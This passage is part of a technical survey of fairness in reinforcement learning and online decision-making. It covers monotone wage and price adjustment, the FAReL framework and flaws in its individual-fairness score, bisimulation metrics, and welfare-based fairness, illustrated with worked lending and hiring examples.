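A firm that doesn't know the best wage has to approach it from below without overshooting. Suppose its cost at wage x is (x − 0.8)², so the best wage is 0.8. The firm tries wages of 0 and 0.1 and observes costs of 0.64 and 0.49, which gives a slope of −1.5. Gradient descent, the standard method, would divide the size of this slope by 2, the curvature of the cost function, and raise the wage by the result, 0.75. The new wage would be 0.85, which is too high, and the firm couldn't lower it again.

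Lagged gradient descent, Salem and colleagues' method, takes the same step from the earlier point, 0, and reaches 0.75. They prove that it never overshoots if the firm starts below the best wage and knows an upper limit on the curvature. It stops when the slope is too small to justify another step. When observations are noisy, the firm averages many measurements at each point and adjusts the distance between the points according to the slope.

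For two groups, the regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible even without the fairness rule. For more groups, Salem and colleagues prove a bound of order T^(2/3) and conjecture that √T is possible. These results require cost functions that curve smoothly towards a single minimum. For less regular functions, Salem and colleagues cite two other papers in which the ban on reversals raises the best possible regret from order T^(2/3) to T^(3/4). After a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000.

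Under such a rule, prices can fall but never rise. Salem and colleagues mention a lawsuit that accused Amazon of raising the prices of essential goods by more than 450 per cent during the pandemic. The rule would have prevented the alleged increases, but it would also stop a shop from passing on higher costs, and Bolton's research suggests that customers object mainly to price increases that exceed the rise in costs.

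### When decisions change who arrives next

None of these models includes the long-term effects that led Jabbari and colleagues to use an MDP, and none uses discounted rewards. Gupta and Kamble, like Heidari and Krause, draw each newcomer at random from the same population, whatever the learner did before. Salem and colleagues use the same groups in every round.

Discounting would make cautious exploration less attractive. At γ = 0.9, a bank that explored for 14,000 rounds would give almost no weight to the profits it earned afterward. It could learn faster by lending more from the start, but it would then have to lend at least that much to everyone forever.

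A more serious problem is that decisions change people. Suppose Ann and Bea have identical records and K = 1. Ann applies while the bank is exploring and gets 0.05. She borrows the rest from an expensive lender and falls behind, so her record moves by 0.5. Bea then applies with Ann's old record and gets 0.9. When Ann returns, fairness in hindsight entitles her to only 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Under this rule, the change in her record counts as a relevant difference, even though the bank's caution helped cause it.

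An MDP with such a rule would also need a memory, because what the bank may do next depends on its past decisions. For fairness in hindsight with a constant K, the bank only has to remember the current minimum for each kind of applicant. Even so, 20 kinds of applicant and ten possible minimums give up to 10²⁰ combinations, and each would be a separate state. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) addresses a related problem with fairness over past allocations, where a perfect memory makes the number of states grow without limit as the horizon gets longer. It solves this by discounting the past, which Heidari and Krause had suggested for future work. Cimpean and colleagues measure fairness over a history of the agent's interactions.

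In other recent work, decisions can change people. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) models how a decision affects someone's later qualifications, but it requires that different groups gain equally on average. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) treats an individual's features as the state of an MDP, so a loan can change them, and assumes her sensitive attribute stays fixed. There still seems to be no rule that compares individuals across time and accounts for how earlier decisions affected them.

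*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) still compares individuals but doesn't model the effects of decisions. Its software checks each new decision against all earlier ones and raises an alarm if two similar people got dissimilar results. Each check took at most a few seconds, even for a model with more than 350 million parameters. Unlike a monitor for group fairness, which needs only summary statistics, the software has to store every past decision.

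The software lists the earlier cases that conflict with the new one so that people can review them, but it can't prevent an unfair decision. With this list, a firm could contact the woman it turned down a year earlier and reconsider her application. Fairness in hindsight would never require the firm to do this.

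## Can a similarity metric be built into reinforcement learning itself?

In an MDP, a firm maximises its discounted reward, which does not include a similarity metric. One remedy is to score the firm's decisions against a metric and have the firm learn to maximise both the score and the reward. Another is to calculate the metric from the MDP, so that two people count as similar if the firm can expect similar things from them, now and later.

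### Fairness as an extra objective

Cimpean and colleagues chose the first remedy. Their framework, FAReL, extends the MDP with a record of which individuals and groups each decision affects, and with a feedback signal that can indicate whether the decision was correct. The feedback is often incomplete, because a firm can't observe how rejected applicants would have performed. After every decision, the software calculates fairness scores over a sliding window of recent decisions, because the number of pairs to compare in the full history grows too quickly.

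Each fairness score is at most 0, and a score of 0 means perfectly fair. The learner treats these scores as extra rewards but keeps them separate from the firm's reward, because adding them together would require deciding in advance how much profit a unit of fairness is worth. A single neural network learns many policies at once. It receives the current state, the number of decisions left and a desired total for each objective, and chooses the action that should lead to those totals. The firm can then examine the possible trade-offs and pick one.

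### Hiring and fraud detection

Cimpean and colleagues tested FAReL in two simulations, with ten training runs of 500,000 decisions each. In the first, an agent builds a team of 100 people from applicants whose features follow official Belgian statistics. In each episode, it sees up to 1,000 applicants, one at a time, along with a summary of the team's skills. An applicant counts as qualified if hiring them would sufficiently improve the team's skills and mix of languages. Employees leave at realistic rates for their age. The group scores compare men with women, and the distance between applicants ignores gender, nationality, age and marital status.

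In the second simulation, a credit card company sees up to 1,000 transactions in a week and decides for each whether to ask the customer for a second proof of identity. It gains 1 from every genuine transaction that goes through and loses 1 from every undetected fraud or cancelled purchase. Customers who get too many requests may leave. The group scores compare two continents with different rates of fraud.

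The table shows the hiring results when the agent optimised only one objective. Each range covers five or six representative policies. Each number is the total shortfall from a perfect score over an episode, so lower is better. The reward figures appear to be shortfalls from 46.5, the highest reward a standard algorithm earned, because an appendix describes shifting every objective so that its maximum is 0.

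| Only objective | Reward | Statistical parity | Individual fairness | Consistency with nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0–5 | 1.1–8.2 | 119–135 | 83–92 |
| Statistical parity | 34–42 | 0.3–0.4 | 53–144 | 53–89 |
| Individual fairness | 32–42 | 1.1–9.0 | 31–37 | 51–84 |
| Consistency | 30–35 | 0.1–1.2 | 102–112 | 0.2–3.0 |

Cimpean and colleagues conclude that group and individual fairness don't necessarily imply each other. One policy trained for parity came within 0.35 of a perfect parity score, but its individual-fairness shortfall of 144 was larger than that of any policy trained only for reward. Another policy, trained for individual fairness, had a parity shortfall of 9.0, also larger than that of any reward-only policy.

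The two individual measures also conflicted. Policies trained for consistency with a person's nearest neighbours did badly on the individual-fairness score, and vice versa. Cimpean and colleagues point out that consistency compares only the decisions, while the individual-fairness score compares the probabilities behind them. A policy that always takes the more likely action can hire everyone, even if it assigns hiring a probability of 0.51 for one applicant and 0.99 for another.

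In further runs, the agent pursued reward, one group measure and one individual measure together. The paper's abstract describes the loss of reward as minor. But if the reward figures are shortfalls from the maximum, the representative hiring policies in the main runs lost at least 17 out of 46.5, or 37 per cent, and many lost more than 70 per cent. The corresponding losses in fraud detection were 9 to 36 per cent of the maximum of 906.

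In hiring, windows of up to 1,000 decisions gave more consistent group fairness than windows of 100, and let the agent achieve both more individual fairness and a higher reward. Cimpean and colleagues caution that fairness over a long window does not guarantee fairness over shorter stretches within it. For example, the firm could treat one month's applicants badly and make up for it with the next month's.

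### What the individual-fairness score measures

FAReL turns the Lipschitz condition into an average:

score = −1 + average over all pairs of [ d(i, j) − D(M_i, M_j) ]

Here d(i, j) is the distance between two people, and D(M_i, M_j) is the difference in their treatment. A pair violates the condition if its bracket is negative. But a positive bracket for a dissimilar pair can cancel a negative one for a similar pair. Suppose applicants A and B are identical, and C is at distance 1 from both.

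| Policy | Chance for A | Chance for B | Chance for C | Lipschitz condition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire A and B, reject C | 1 | 1 | 0 | satisfied | −1 |
| Hire A, reject B, toss a coin for C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | violated | −1 |
| Toss a coin for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | satisfied | −0.33 |

The second policy treats two identical people in opposite ways but gets the same score as the first. The coin toss gets the best score, as would hiring everyone or rejecting everyone.

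The coin toss would score highest whatever the distances were. For a given set of people, the average of d(i, j) is constant, so the agent can raise its score only by reducing the average difference in treatment over all pairs, whether or not the people in them are similar. The metric therefore doesn't affect which policy is best. An agent could change the distance term only by changing who is in the window, for example by driving some customers away.

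There is also a problem with the distance that Cimpean and colleagues used in most of their experiments. They add up the differences between two people's features to get a number h, and then set

d(i, j) = e^(−0.1·h)

For identical people h = 0, so d = 1. Two applicants who differ only by 30 years of experience have d = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. Thus d measures similarity rather than distance. With d in the Lipschitz condition, a firm could treat identical applicants in opposite ways but would have to treat very different ones almost the same. Cimpean and colleagues remark that a similarity measure could replace the distance, but they don't make the change to the condition that this would require.

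For a given set of people, this reversal changes the level of the scores but not which policy scores best, because the distance term is a constant either way. Cimpean and colleagues scored the same ten fraud-detection policies with the exponential formula and with the Bray–Curtis distance, which is 0 for identical transactions. The totals ran from −125 to −148 with the first and from −563 to −689 with the second. Each policy treated customers the same way in both calculations, so under the printed formula the whole gap comes from the distance term, which doesn't depend on treatment. Cimpean and colleagues instead took the gap as a sign that stakeholders must choose the metric carefully. A third metric in the comparison adds nothing, because its formula reduces to the exponential one, and the two sets of scores agree to five decimal places.

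The flaws also help explain a result that Cimpean and colleagues found counterintuitive. Individual fairness improved when they biased the reward by adding 0.1 for men, or for Belgian men. The bonus probably made it more profitable to hire everyone, which earns a good fairness score. A policy that hires everyone has no gap between men and women in hiring rates, either overall or among the qualified or unqualified. The share of its decisions that are correct equals the share of its hires who are qualified, so the gap between men and women must be the same on both measures. In the paper's tables, 15 of the 60 representative policies trained with a biased reward show exactly this pattern, compared with none of the 30 trained without bias. Those 15 include the policies with the best individual-fairness scores in all the hiring experiments.

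The claim that group fairness doesn't imply individual fairness still holds, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the consistency measure. Policies trained for parity treated near neighbours inconsistently almost as often as policies trained only for reward. The main individual-fairness score shows only that some policies trained for parity gave people very different chances, and those differences may have been justified.

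A better score would use a true distance and count only violations, by averaging max(0, D(M_i, M_j) − d(i, j)). The first and third policies in the example would then have no violations, while the second would have an average violation of 1/3. An average over thousands of pairs could still hide one person's bad treatment, but good treatment of others couldn't offset it.

### Similar prospects

A bisimulation metric measures how differently an MDP behaves from two starting states. Ferns and co-workers introduced it in 2004, without fairness in mind. Two states are close if every action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close:

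d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W(s, t, a) ]

R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward of action a in state s. W(s, t, a) is the Earthmover distance between the distributions of next states after taking a in s and after taking a in t. W is computed using d as the distance between states, so d appears on both sides of the formula. To calculate d, one sets all distances to 0 and applies the formula to every pair of states repeatedly until the distances converge.

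In the earlier lending example, a loan to an established customer earns 1, and a first loan to a new customer loses 2 but makes her established. Let d be the distance between the two customers. If the bank lends to both, the rewards differ by 3 and both customers end up established, so future states add nothing to the distance. If it declines both, the rewards are equal and neither customer's state changes, which gives γ·d. The distance d is therefore the larger of 3 and γ·d, which is 3.

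Suppose Dana is another new customer, just as reliable as the first, who will take her business to another bank after one loan. The immediate rewards are the same for both women. After the loan, the first is an established customer who can earn the bank 1 in every round, and Dana is gone. Those two states are 1 / (1 − γ) apart, so the two new customers are γ / (1 − γ) apart. This distance grows with the weight the bank gives to future rewards, from 1 at γ = 0.5 to 9 at γ = 0.9.

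The metric also limits how different two states' long-run values can be. If V*(s) is the discounted total from state s when the agent always acts optimally, then

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

The proof compares the same action in s and t. Its rewards in the two states differ by at most the first term in the formula. If the inequality holds for the next states, their expected values differ by at most W, so the discounted future adds at most γ·W. The action's values in s and t therefore differ by at most d(s, t), and so do the values of the best actions. In the lending example at γ = 0.9, an established customer is worth 10 and a new one 7, a difference of 3, which equals the bound. At γ = 0.5, they are worth 2 and 0, a difference of 2 against a bound of 3.

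### Making two groups behave alike

*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to groups. It replaces the maximum over actions with an average over the actions the current policy takes. The resulting distance bounds the difference between the returns the policy earns from members of two groups. A small distance therefore means similar returns from both groups, which is the long-run form of statistical parity that Satija and colleagues use.

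To achieve this, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues change what the agent sees, rather than constraining the policy as most methods would, and then let an ordinary learning algorithm maximise the reward. Their method, Bisimulator, adds a learned correction to the reward for each group. It can also change how the agent's observations develop. For instance, when a member of the disadvantaged group repays, the credit score that the bank sees can rise by a larger amount, although the borrower's real chance of repaying stays the same. To choose comparisons, the method matches people who hold similar ranks in their own groups, much like the relative similarity of Xu and Strohmer.

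In a lending simulation with 10,000 applications per episode, the standard algorithm PPO lent to 95 per cent of the applicants in the advantaged group who would have repaid, but to only 42 per cent in the other group. With Bisimulator, both rates were 100 per cent. The bank's return was about 7 per cent lower than with PPO, and the final gap between the groups' credit scores was about a quarter smaller. In a harder version, where repayment also depended on a hidden trait, both rates were again 100 per cent and the return was about 5 per cent higher than with PPO. A bank that lent to everybody would also reach 100 per cent in both groups, because this measure ignores loans to people who default.

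In a simulation of college admissions, applicants could pay to raise their test scores. Among applicants who would have succeeded, PPO admitted everyone in the advantaged group and 22 per cent of the disadvantaged group. Bisimulator raised the 22 per cent to 100 per cent with almost no loss of return, partly by lowering the cost of improving a score for the disadvantaged group. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compare this to subsidised education. They don't study fairness between individuals.

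### Could the same metric protect individuals?

A regulator could use a bisimulation metric d in the Lipschitz condition, requiring the action probabilities in any two states to differ by no more than the distance between the states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, multiplying d by 1 − γ keeps all distances between 0 and 1.

This would close a gap in exact fairness, which let one of the earlier company's two branches reject every applicant from the new pool. Hiring from that pool earns 0.8 in the branch that has done it before and 0.2 in the other, while the familiar pool earns 0.6 in both. At γ = 0.5, the bisimulation distance between the branches is 0.6, or 0.3 after rescaling. If the experienced branch always hires from the new pool, the other must do so with probability at least 0.7. The inexperienced branch would then earn less than it could, so this condition, unlike exact fairness,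 can cost a fully informed firm money.

The condition works best when a state describes one person, as a credit record does. In FAReL's hiring simulation, the state also includes the current team, so two identical applicants who arrive at different times can be far apart under the metric. This may be reasonable if the team now needs different skills, but it means the firm's earlier choices can make the second applicant count as different from the first.

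The version of the metric that Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues use would be circular here, because it depends on how the policy already treats people. Suppose every loan earns 1 and has no later effects, and a bank approves men with probability 0.8 and women with probability 0.3. The expected rewards per round are then 0.8 and 0.3, so the rescaled distance between a man and a woman is 0.5. This equals the difference in their treatment, so the bank meets the fairness condition. With the version that takes the maximum over actions, the distance is 0, because lending to either earns the same, and the bank fails the condition. The circularity does no harm when comparing groups, since the aim there is to shrink the distance rather than to justify unequal treatment with it.

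But even with the maximum over actions, any bias in the reward carries over into the metric. Suppose two employees do equally good work, but their manager rates one at 0.7 and the other at 0.6 in every round. At γ = 0.9, the distance between them is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, or 0.1 after rescaling, when it should be 0. The firm may then treat them differently because of the manager's prejudice. Even without prejudice, Dana's case raises the earlier objection to treating reward as merit.

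A learner also has to estimate rewards and transitions before it can calculate the metric. If the MDP is known, the learner can safely stop the repeated calculation at any point, because the distances start at 0 and only grow towards their final values. As in Ilvento's method, distances that are too small cost the bank money but don't permit unfairness. But distances estimated from a few early borrowers can also be too large, which could permit unfairness. A cautious learner would have to use the smallest distances consistent with its data, and so treat people nearly alike until it had learned more.

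### Counting what each person receives

The metrics above compare people by their features or by what the firm can earn from them. A welfare function, like those of Cousins and colleagues, instead combines the discounted totals of the people affected. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, use the generalised Gini function:

welfare = w₁ · (lowest total) + w₂ · (second lowest) + …, with w₁ > w₂ > … > 0

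With two users, and weights of 2/3 on the lower total and 1/3 on the higher, totals of 10 and 4 have a welfare of 6, while totals of 7 and 6 have a welfare of 6.33. The second result is better by this measure, although the users receive less overall.

Siddique and colleagues want a fair policy to be efficient and to favour transfers from better-off to worse-off users. They also require the "equal treatment of equals", which they satisfy by assuming that all users are equal, so welfare stays the same if two users swap their totals. This requirement resembles individual fairness, but it doesn't use a metric to measure how similar users are, and a reckless borrower has the same claim as a careful one. Equal users can also receive different amounts. For example, two identical users with totals of 10 and 6 have a welfare of 7.33, which is higher than the welfare of 6.5 they would have with totals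 of 6.5 each.

The best policy under this function can change partway through. Suppose the bank first gave Ann 10 and Ben nothing, and now has to choose between giving Ben 10 and giving each of them 5. With weights of 5/9 and 4/9 and no discounting, giving Ben 10 is better over both rounds, because it leaves both with 10. An agent that counts only future rewards, and so ignores Ann's first 10, would give each of them 5. Siddique and colleagues show that the best policy does not change in this way for long-run average rewards, under a mild assumption about which states the agent can reach. They also prove that a fair policy for discounted rewards is nearly fair for average rewards if γ is close enough to 1.

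They adapted three standard learning algorithms and tested them on conserving two species, controlling traffic lights for four roads and sharing bandwidth among 16 computers. The adapted algorithms distributed benefits more evenly, though they usually reduced the average benefit modestly. The two species were sea otters and the abalone they eat. The assumption that all users are equal was therefore a choice about whose interests should count, not a finding that the users were alike.

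*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to treating like cases alike. The basic version of its method compares agents that differ only in a sensitive attribute, and penalises gaps in both the rewards they have already received and the rewards they are predicted to receive. The penalty adds up absolute differences, so a gap in one pair can't cancel a gap in another. In a game where agents with the sensitive attribute move more slowly and so gather less, the method produced fairer policies than ordinary PPO, and agents with and without the attribute gave up similar shares of their rewards. But the method has no scale of similarity, so it doesn't protect two agents who differ slightly in some other respect.

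*FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) searches for unfairness in teams of agents after training. It measures fairness with Jain's index, which is the square of the sum of the agents' rewards, divided by the number of agents times the sum of their squared rewards. Three agents with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 score 9 / (3 × 5) = 0.6, while equal rewards score 1. With the same testing budget, the method found on average more than three times as many unfair episodes as the strongest alternative. However, a team would also score as unfair if one agent earned less because it was less capable.

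### Limiting decisions or their results

A Lipschitz condition could apply to the probabilities of a policy's decisions or to the long-run benefits people get from them. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this difference for one-off decisions. Action fairness requires people with the same record to have the same chance of each decision, whatever their group, while outcome fairness requires them to have the same expected benefit. This benefit can differ from the decision-maker's reward. In the paper's insurance example, the company maximises revenue, but the fairness condition concerns customers' welfare.

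The two requirements can conflict. Suppose people can get a job only through a training programme, which leads to one for 60 per cent of participants from one group and 40 per cent from another, even among people with the same record, because some have to care for relatives or lack transport. If both groups have the same chance of admission, the second group is less likely to get jobs. To equalise job chances, the programme would have to give the second group one and a half times the first group's chance of admission, so it can meet both requirements only by admitting nobody. Bian and colleagues derive conditions under which a policy can meet both requirements, and otherwise look for good compromises between the two and the decision-maker's reward. Like La Malfa and colleagues, they compare only people who are otherwise identical, so they do not compare applicants whose test scores differ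 by even one point.

Limiting each decision may not be enough over many rounds. Suppose two borrowers start 0.02 apart, and in each round a bank gives them chances of a loan that differ by exactly the distance between them. If the distance never changes, the discounted gap in their chances at γ = 0.9 is 0.02 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. If each round's loans increase the distance between their records by 5 per cent, the gap becomes 0.02 / (1 − 0.9 × 1.05) ≈ 0.36, although the bank satisfies the Lipschitz condition in every round. Xue and colleagues impose a Lipschitz condition on an entire policy, but in their bandit problem a decision never changes anyone's record, so this growth can't occur.

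A bisimulation metric takes such growth into account, and it doesn't have to use the firm's reward. A regulator could replace the reward difference in the formula with a distance c(s, t) from a panel or a public metric:

d(s, t) = c(s, t) + γ · max over actions a of W(s, t, a)

The regulator would then decide which present differences matter, and the MDP would determine how much each adds to the difference between two people's futures. This would remove the manager's biased ratings from the comparison, unless the ratings also affected what happened to the employees next. If one missed a promotion because of a low rating, the formula would count their diverging careers as a reason to treat them differently.
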